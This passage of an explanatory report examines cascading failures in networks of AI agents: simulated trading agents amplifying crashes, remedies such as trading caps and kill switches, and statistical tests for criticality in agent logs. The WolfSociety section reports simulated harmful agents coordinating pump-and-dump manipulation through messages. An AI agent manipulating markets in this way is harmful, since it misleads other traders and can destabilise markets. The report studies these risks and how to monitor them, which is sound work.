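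Kohli's simulated markets never came close to this critical share. In the main version, four times as much selling moved the price only twice as far, so a cascade slowed down as it grew. In a harsher version, the price fell in proportion to sales and every agent followed the risk rules. With agents holding 20% of the market, the estimated κ was only 0.06, which enlarges a fall by about 6%. Even so, in the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents pushed the index down by at least 10.5%. The estimate of κ covers only reactions to the previous day's price change and may be too low. But it suggests that most of this drop came from agents reacting to the same outside shock, and that their own sales set off little further selling.

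In the main version, the agents' effect in the worst 1% of periods was at least 0.62% when they held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. With the same opinions, older automated advisers that review each client once a month would have caused roughly half to two-thirds as much damage. Normal volatility rose only from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the problem.

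Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of 39.7%, by about 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, they made the final low slightly less severe, because they sold early and began buying back before prices reached the bottom.

### When a coordinated minority can bring down a market

Harmful agents that work together are another source of correlated errors. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 to 2,000 agents that traded in one market and exchanged messages for 30 days. In the main scenario, a "pump and dump", harmful agents talked up an asset to sell it at an inflated price. The study counted a run as a collapse if harmful messages spread widely while prices were severely distorted or trading was severely strained.

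The chance of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of agents were harmful in a society of 100, and when 2.2% were harmful in a society of 2,000. The number of harmful agents needed therefore rose from about five to 44, and a fixed number of them did less damage in a larger society. A security target that allowed 3% of agents to be compromised would keep the chance of collapse below 50% with 100 agents, but not with 2,000. The transition was also abrupt where the researchers could measure it, with the chance of collapse rising from 10% to 90% as the harmful share grew by only 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points.

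Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the critical share by an average of 1.7 percentage points across societies of 300 and 1,000 agents. Making the agents more conformist had no clear effect, although conformity is decisive when a minority tries to overturn a settled opinion. The number of agents reached by a harmful message mattered more in the market.

Most agents in this simulation followed fixed rules, and a language model controlled only a few. The critical share also fell with size when Zhang and colleagues used five other language models. But in a smaller set of runs that compared rule-only societies with mixed ones, the size effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The percentages also depend heavily on the type of manipulation. When harmful agents traded with one another to fake demand, there was no collapse even when their share reached 12%, the largest tested.

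### What the remedies reduce and what they cost

Kohli tested several remedies by running the same simulated market with and without each one. The table shows how each remedy changed the agents' effect in the worst 1% of five-day periods and clients' risk-adjusted yearly returns. Agents held 5% of the market. The figures in brackets are 95% margins of error.

| Remedy | Change in worst market-wide losses | Change in clients' returns, percentage points |
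|---|---|---|
| Ten developers with equal shares | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| More personal advice | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
| Large random changes to agents' opinions | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Cap on agents' trading during heavy flows | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Different risk limits for different agents | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
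| Spread trades, trading cap and different limits together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

Using different models did not reduce market-wide losses. Agents' opinions about stocks mostly move money from one stock to another, while a market-wide loss requires agents to sell nearly everything at once, and their risk rules make them do this. Using different models does help if one developer's model is compromised. A false signal to a developer serving 80% of agents lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the developer was one of ten with equal shares. When the same signal reached every developer, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% in both cases. Using different models had no measurable cost for clients in the simulation, but Ross and colleagues point out that each firm has a reason to choose the most capable model, even if everyone would be safer with a mixture of models.

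Staggering trades leaves more time to find buyers. It worked best against rules that trigger sales after a loss, where it cut the worst market-wide losses by 34%. Against rules that trigger sales when volatility rises, different limits worked much better, with a 65% reduction. Clients gained from staggering because slower trades moved prices less. In a real crash, however, a firm that sells slowly while its rivals sell immediately will get worse prices, so firms may not adopt staggering unless a regulator requires it.

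Trading halts can stop a slide quickly, as in 2010, but they also stop trades that would correct the price and prevent people who need cash from selling. They also don't fix a model or its data, so agents may resume the same sales when the market reopens. Kohli tested a milder measure, a cap on agents' daily trading once their flow passed a set level. The strictest cap reduced the worst losses by 59%, but it restricted trading on 54% of days. A looser cap, combined with staggered trades and different risk limits, applied on only 0.7% of days.

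The Bank of England is also studying "kill switches" for AI trading, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A switch that turned off all agents at once would remove buyers as well as sellers, much as the automatic pauses did in 2010. Switching off only the faulty agents would avoid this, but somebody would have to identify them in time.

None of the three studies isolated the effect of giving agents different data. Suppose 1,000 agents have a correlation of 0.3, and an operator divides them into five groups with separate data sources. If this removes all correlation between groups, the variance of the agents' average falls from 0.30 to 0.06. If half the correlation between groups remains because they still use similar models, the variance falls only to 0.18. Some groups will also have worse data, and prices will adjust more slowly to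 accurate news. Random variation did not work as a substitute in Kohli's simulation. It raised yearly trading to about 11 times the value of clients' portfolios, compared with a normal level of about one times, and made market-wide losses worse.

These figures are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting losses, because nobody yet has the large-scale data on agents' trades needed to test the model. Kohli also leaves out traders who look for other people's forced sales. These traders might steady the market by buying, or deepen the fall by selling first.

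### How much agents trade today

Autonomous trading by agents still appears to be rare. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that the use of agents in systemically important financial functions remained limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so an operator can't use them as the agents' share of the market in Kohli's formula.

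Officials have nevertheless become more worried. In October 2025, committee member Jonathan Hall told Parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets then (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control groups of agents, and that common technologies and providers are linking financial firms more closely. The Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are now testing agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

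Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. They found that banks made only partial use of AI, but warn that their most detailed figures, from spring 2023, are probably out of date. Asset managers used AI mainly to support human decisions, and funds that advertised their use of it did no better or worse than others. Flash crashes had so far done limited harm, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. Cecchetti and colleagues still recommend stronger trading halts, because faster reactions could spread a crash beyond high-frequency traders. They reject the argument that AI will steady markets by processing information better than people, because it assumes perfect markets. The simulations by Ross and colleagues suggest that AI's effect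 on market stability depends on whether the information that agents share is accurate.

Counts of autonomous agents also leave out people who trade on an AI system's advice. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. If many of them ask the same chatbot whether to sell during a crash, their trades may be correlated even though each investor makes the final decision.

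## Testing data for criticality

A network near its critical point produces cascades of all sizes, so the last step is to look for this pattern in its records. Several harmless processes leave almost the same pattern, and most of the work is ruling them out. The operator needs a log of events, such as errors, sales or cancelled orders, with at least the time of each event and the agent involved.

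### Separating one cascade from another

The best logs also record what each event responded to, so the operator can trace every event back to the start of its chain and separate cascades that run at the same time. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, did this for teams of agents by labelling every statement with the original claim it descended from.

If the log contains only times, researchers usually choose a maximum gap and count consecutive events separated by less than this as one cascade. The gap needs to be long enough to keep each cascade whole but short enough to separate unrelated ones. *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media* (Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) describes increasing the gap gradually and using the value at which separate bursts begin to merge into one that spans much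 of the record. This value was about 25 minutes for Twitter and eight hours for Telegram, so a gap borrowed from another network could be wrong by a factor of about 20.

Gaps in activity cannot separate cascades that overlap. If disturbances arrive at random, once an hour on average, and a cascade lasts 20 minutes, there is a 28% chance that another will start before it ends. The two then look like one larger cascade. Splitting the log by content before looking for gaps, for example by the invoice or claim involved, removes much of this overlap.

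Cascades still running when the record ends cause the opposite error. *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents* (Bessone and Plantec, 2026) simulated 256 simple agents that signal with lights, and excluded unfinished cascades because their final size was unknown. Leaving them out mostly removes long cascades, so the record should be many times longer than the longest cascade.

### Estimating R

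If the data show what triggered every event, R is the fraction of events triggered by other events. If 50 outside faults led to 1,000 events in total, R is 950/1,000 = 0.95 and the mean cascade size is 20.

Dividing the number of active agents in each hour by the number in the hour before can overestimate R, because it also counts agents that go wrong because of outside faults. Suppose that ten agents go wrong every hour, five because of other agents and five because of new outside faults. R is 0.5, but the division gives 1. Bessone and Plantec point out that such a ratio, taken over a whole run, approaches 1 whenever there is a lot of activity, because the numerator and denominator contain almost the same numbers.

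If only the times are known, the standard tool is the Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

rate at time t = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of outside events, the tᵢ are the times of earlier events, and φ describes how an event's influence fades. *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) explains that the model is equivalent to a branching process. R is the area under φ. A computer searches for the μ and φ that make the recorded times most likely.

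Missing records can make a dangerous network look safe. If a log contains a random half of all events, an operator who counts direct links finds R = 0.475 instead of 0.95, and expects a mean cascade of 1.9 instead of 20. A more robust estimate uses the correlation between activity in one generation and activity in later ones. If outside faults arrive at a steady rate, this correlation is multiplied by R with each generation. Missing events reduce all the correlations by the same proportion, so correlations of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.361 after one, two and three generations still give R = 0.95.

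### Why a straight line on a log plot misleads

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and many claims of criticality began with such a line. However, a safe network can also produce a line that looks straight over two orders of magnitude in cascade size. At R = 0.95, for example, the mean cascade has only 20 nodes, but the size cutoff is near 2/(1 − R)² = 800. At size 100, the cutoff makes cascades only 12% less frequent than under a pure power law. This difference is too small to notice on a plot where frequencies fall a thousandfold between sizes 1 and 100.

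The table shows how many disturbances reach a given size if the number of nodes that each node affects follows a Poisson distribution.

| Size reached | R = 0.95 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 22% | 26% |
| 100 or more | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.15% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 or more | less than one in a billion | 0.8% |

Critical and slightly subcritical networks differ clearly only in their rare, large cascades. In a record of 200 cascades, we would expect about five to reach 1,000 nodes or more if the network is critical, and probably none if R = 0.95. This comparison works only if the network has far more than 1,000 nodes.

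*First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports an experiment that demonstrates the problem on a real computer. A program ran a queue of calculations, and each calculation that missed its deadline added new ones to the queue. Over 31,903 cascades, the mean size was 12.8, which gives R = 0.92. The sizes still followed a power law up to a cutoff at about 307, with an exponent of 1.49, very close to the critical value of 3/2.

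### Comparing the power law with its rivals

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published the usual test in 2009. Applied to cascade sizes, it has four steps:

1. Choose the smallest size to include, s_min, since small cascades often depart from a power law. For each candidate, fit a power law to the cascades of at least that size and measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Keep the candidate with the smallest gap.
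2. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood instead of drawing a line through the plot. For n cascades of sizes sᵢ, it is approximately 1 + n / Σ ln[sᵢ/(s_min − ½)].
3. Generate 1,000 artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each in the same way, and count how many have a larger gap than the real data. Notarmuzi and colleagues reject a model if fewer than 10% do.
4. Fit rival distributions to the same cascades and compare their likelihoods. The rivals should include a lognormal distribution, an exponential one and a power law with a cutoff.

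Passing the third step means only that the data don't rule out a power law. In one of Bessone and Plantec's simulations, the agents could see so little of their surroundings that the network split into separate clusters, and no cascade could reach all of it. Practically all the artificial data sets still fitted a power law worse than the simulation's data did. The size exponent, however, was 1.69. Cascade durations provide a further check, because at the critical point of a simple branching process, the average size of a cascade grows with the square of its duration.

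If the power law with a cutoff fits best, the cutoff gives another estimate of R, 1 − √(2/cutoff). But the network's finite size can also cause a cutoff. To distinguish this from the effect of R, the operator can compare a small deployment with a large one. At R = 0.95 the cutoff stays near 800 whether there are 10,000 agents or a million, while at R = 1 it grows with the network. The agents in both deployments must do the same kind of work, and the two samples must contain equal numbers of cascades, because a larger sample usually has a larger maximum.

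### When outside shocks look like spreading

The operator should then repeat the whole analysis on shuffled data, keeping the number of events on each day but assigning them new random times within the day. This removes any triggering between events but preserves the difference between busy and quiet days. If the estimate of R hardly changes, the original estimate came from that difference.

A quick way to estimate R is to divide the variance of the daily event counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for independent events at a steady rate, and triggering raises it to 1/(1 − R)². However, a log that averages 1,000 events on quiet days and 2,000 on busy days, with equal numbers of both, has a ratio of about 168 even if no event triggers another. The formula then gives R = 0.92, although the true value is zero. Even when activity is steady, the formula works only for a single stream of events,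 according to *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015).

This kind of error led to a dispute about financial markets. Filimonov and Sornette had estimated R at 0.7 to 0.8 for E-mini contracts, the futures at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) allowed for influence that fades slowly, which the earlier model had missed, and found that R had stayed close to 1 for a decade.

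Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* with artificial data, generating independent events for every trading day from 1998 to 2012 at that day's real average rate. Because the events were independent, R was zero, but fits over two-month windows gave estimates near 1 for most of the period, and the fits passed the standard check.

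Filimonov and Sornette identified other sources of error. On 18 September 2007, an unexpectedly large cut in US interest rates set off a burst of trading, which Hardiman and colleagues' method would mostly attribute to traders reacting to one another. Exchanges also sent out events in bundles, which can inflate the estimate of R. When Filimonov and Sornette bundled independent events by the second and then spread each bundle over a millisecond, the estimate rose from zero to 0.86.

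These tests prove that the method can find criticality where there is none, but not that it did so in the real market. Filimonov and Sornette's estimates cover reactions within tens of minutes and may miss slower ones. They also acknowledge that a fit ignores triggers from before the record began, which lowers the estimate of R. *Hawkes processes in finance* accepts that influence in markets fades slowly and that the earlier model was therefore biased. The data leave R between about 0.7 and 1, so the average cascade could be three events or more. An operator should state the time scale of any estimate, fit the model only to periods of steady activity, and leave out days with known outside shocks, as Filimonov and Sornette did with scheduled economic news.

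### What tests on agents have found

*World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027) reports 22 experiments on agents doing long tasks, such as handling retail customers' requests or searching documents. At each step, Song and Cai compared the state of the task implied by the agent's actions with the real state. They defined a cascade as an unbroken run of steps in which the two differed by more than a set amount.

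The abstract reports power-law behaviour, but the paper concludes that the evidence doesn't support a "universal or sharply defined critical regime". On the retail task, a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff both fitted better than a pure power law. Errors clustered more than independent errors would, but a simple model in which an error tends to persist from one step to the next explained part of the clustering. Stress that the researchers added to a puzzle predicted collapse almost perfectly, with a score of 0.979 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Stress that arose naturally on the retail task predicted later failure with a score of only 0.616, about as well as the task's difficulty did.

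The largest cascades grew with the length of the task. This is weak evidence of criticality, because an agent that never notices its mistake stays wrong until the task ends, so longer tasks would produce larger cascades anyway. The experiments followed errors within single agents, so they provide little evidence of how errors spread between agents.

Venkatesh and Cui studied more than 1.5 million interactions in actual teams of 8 to 512 agents. They measured the size of a cascade by counting all the steps that followed from one original claim, including delegated subtasks, revisions, objections and merged results. The largest cascade had 1,320 steps. A power law with exponent 2.22 and a cutoff fitted the cascade sizes better than a pure power law or a lognormal distribution.

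Venkatesh and Cui suggest that the teams operate near a critical point, but the exponent of 2.22 is well above 3/2. They also propose that agents prefer to work on claims that have already attracted work, and this preference can produce heavy tails by itself. When they analysed each combination of task and network separately, the cutoffs for chains of delegation were 15 to 61 steps, so a power law could hold only over a short range.

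The largest cascades grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, or about 34-fold from 8 agents to 512. But Venkatesh and Cui gave larger teams more work, so this growth could reflect larger tasks. These cascades are a normal part of teamwork, and become harmful only when agents open more lines of work than they can merge. Of the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed. When Venkatesh and Cui made agents merge their results once too many lines were open, task success rose by between 2% and 12%, and the largest cascades became smaller.

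Van Rooyen argues on theoretical grounds that such systems don't organise themselves to a critical point. In his model, an AI system has to check each output before a deadline. Unchecked outputs go out anyway and create further tasks, so R is the average number of new tasks per unchecked output, multiplied by the share of outputs that go unchecked. R approaches 1 only if nearly all outputs go unchecked, each creates about one new task, and hardly any work comes from outside, and he writes that "nothing tunes the system toward" that point. But his argument treats the system's settings as fixed, and in practice people keep changing them.

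### How human social media compare

The evidence for criticality is stronger for people than for agents. Notarmuzi and colleagues analysed 905 million events from six platforms, including Twitter, Telegram and Weibo, over periods of up to ten years, treating each hashtag as a separate series. Most series were well below the critical point, but the nearly 20% that were within 5% of it contained 53% of all events. How close agents are to criticality may also vary by topic, so an operator should estimate R separately for different kinds of content.

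The size exponent across all series was close to 9/4, the value expected from a model in which people weigh their own opinion, public news and what their contacts do. This model fitted about half of the individual series better than a simple branching model did. Popular hashtags about music and television tended to spread after a single exposure, while political ones usually needed several. This resembles the difference between an error that one agent can pass on and an opinion that takes several contacts to establish.

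The method covers only series with at least two cascades of more than ten events, so it leaves out hashtags that never caught on. Concerts and elections produce bursts of posts without any spreading between users, and these bursts could account for some of the apparent criticality.

### Could deployment and restrictions hold a network near the critical point?

Self-organized criticality needs a slow drive that raises R and a release, set off by large cascades, that lowers it again. In the sandpile, the drive is the falling grains and the release is the sand lost over the edge. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) describes similar cycles in human systems. Train operators cut the spare time in their timetables until a major breakdown, and regulators then make them restore some of it. In an epidemic, people take precautions as cases rise and relax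 as they fall, which may keep R near 1.

In networks of agents and users, growing deployment and the relaxed checks mentioned earlier could be the drive. As long as little goes wrong, firms have reason to connect more agents and give them more permissions, which raises R. Restrictions after serious incidents could be the release. Testing this hypothesis would require measuring R over several years, before and after restrictions.

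The result depends on how often disturbances occur. Suppose deployment raises R by 0.02 a month, and operators lower it by 0.1 whenever a cascade reaches 1,000 agents. With 1,000 disturbances a month, such a cascade typically happens when R is about 0.95. R then falls to 0.85 and starts rising again, so the restrictions keep the network below the critical point. With only ten disturbances a month, R usually passes 1 before the first such cascade, which may then reach much of the network.

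Bouchaud shows that when a system repeatedly drifts through the critical point, its cascade sizes follow a power law with exponent 2 instead of 3/2, because the record combines periods with different values of R. Such a system also produces more system-wide cascades than expected from the power law.

Restrictions may not work as a reliable release. A firm that suffers an incident may restrict its own agents while its competitors keep expanding. A new model can change R overnight, so the drive is not always slow. Restrictions may also follow failures unrelated to R, such as a flaw in a shared model. Growth and restrictions could plausibly keep R moving within a broad range, but there is little reason to expect it to settle at exactly 1.

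An operator could test the hypothesis by adding checks that lower R. If the network organises itself, R will rise again, because firms will use the extra safety to connect more agents or give them more freedom. If R stays down for a year while firms remain free to expand, the hypothesis is probably wrong for that network.

### Warning signs, and jumps that come without them

A system that is losing stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Bouchaud gives the simplest case, in which a deviation from the normal state shrinks at a rate κ while random shocks of strength σ keep pushing the system away:

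recovery time = 1/κ, variance = σ²/(2κ)

Both grow without limit as κ approaches zero. Near the critical point, a network's recovery time is about 1/(1 − R) generations, or 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. An operator can measure this time by introducing small, harmless faults and timing how long their effects last.

The two signs are most useful together. If the variance and the recovery time both double, the network has become less stable. If only the variance doubles, the outside shocks have probably become stronger. Estimating a long recovery time takes an even longer record. If a generation lasts ten minutes, recovery at R = 0.99 takes about 17 hours, and the operator needs weeks of data from a period in which nothing else changed.

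Good control can also make the danger harder to measure. Bouchaud compares this to balancing a stick on a fingertip, where the closer the stick is to upright, the harder it is to tell how fast it would fall. Likewise, an operator who stops nearly every disturbance early has few cascades left from which to estimate R.

Slower recovery can also be a sign of an approaching abrupt jump if the network nears it gradually, but the warning may come late. In the earlier example of conforming agents, a population of 1,000 flips when 284 stubborn agents have joined. With 250, a small deviation still shrinks to 62% of its size in each round, so the population seems to recover quickly. Yet only 34 more stubborn agents are enough to flip it, and hysteresis then makes the change hard to reverse.

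In van Rooyen's model, the system collapses well before R reaches 1. If each unchecked output creates one new task on average, and the deadline equals the average time a check takes, it collapses at R = 0.64. Cascades at that point average only 2.8 tasks, so an operator who waited for very large cascades would get no warning. In eight runs of the computer experiment, the queue collapsed at 69% to 80% of capacity, sometimes well before the calculated limit, because chance fluctuations can make a system collapse early. Van Rooyen therefore considers warning signs reliable only at some distance from the limit, or when averaged over many systems that share the work.

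Some jumps give no warning because the network's stability doesn't change beforehand. The overnight software update in the invoice example can overturn a convention that recovered fully from every small disturbance the day before. Slower recovery wouldn't reveal a flaw in a shared model either. Operators have to test for such failures directly, by trying updates on a small group of agents and by giving many agents the same unusual input before one occurs in real use.
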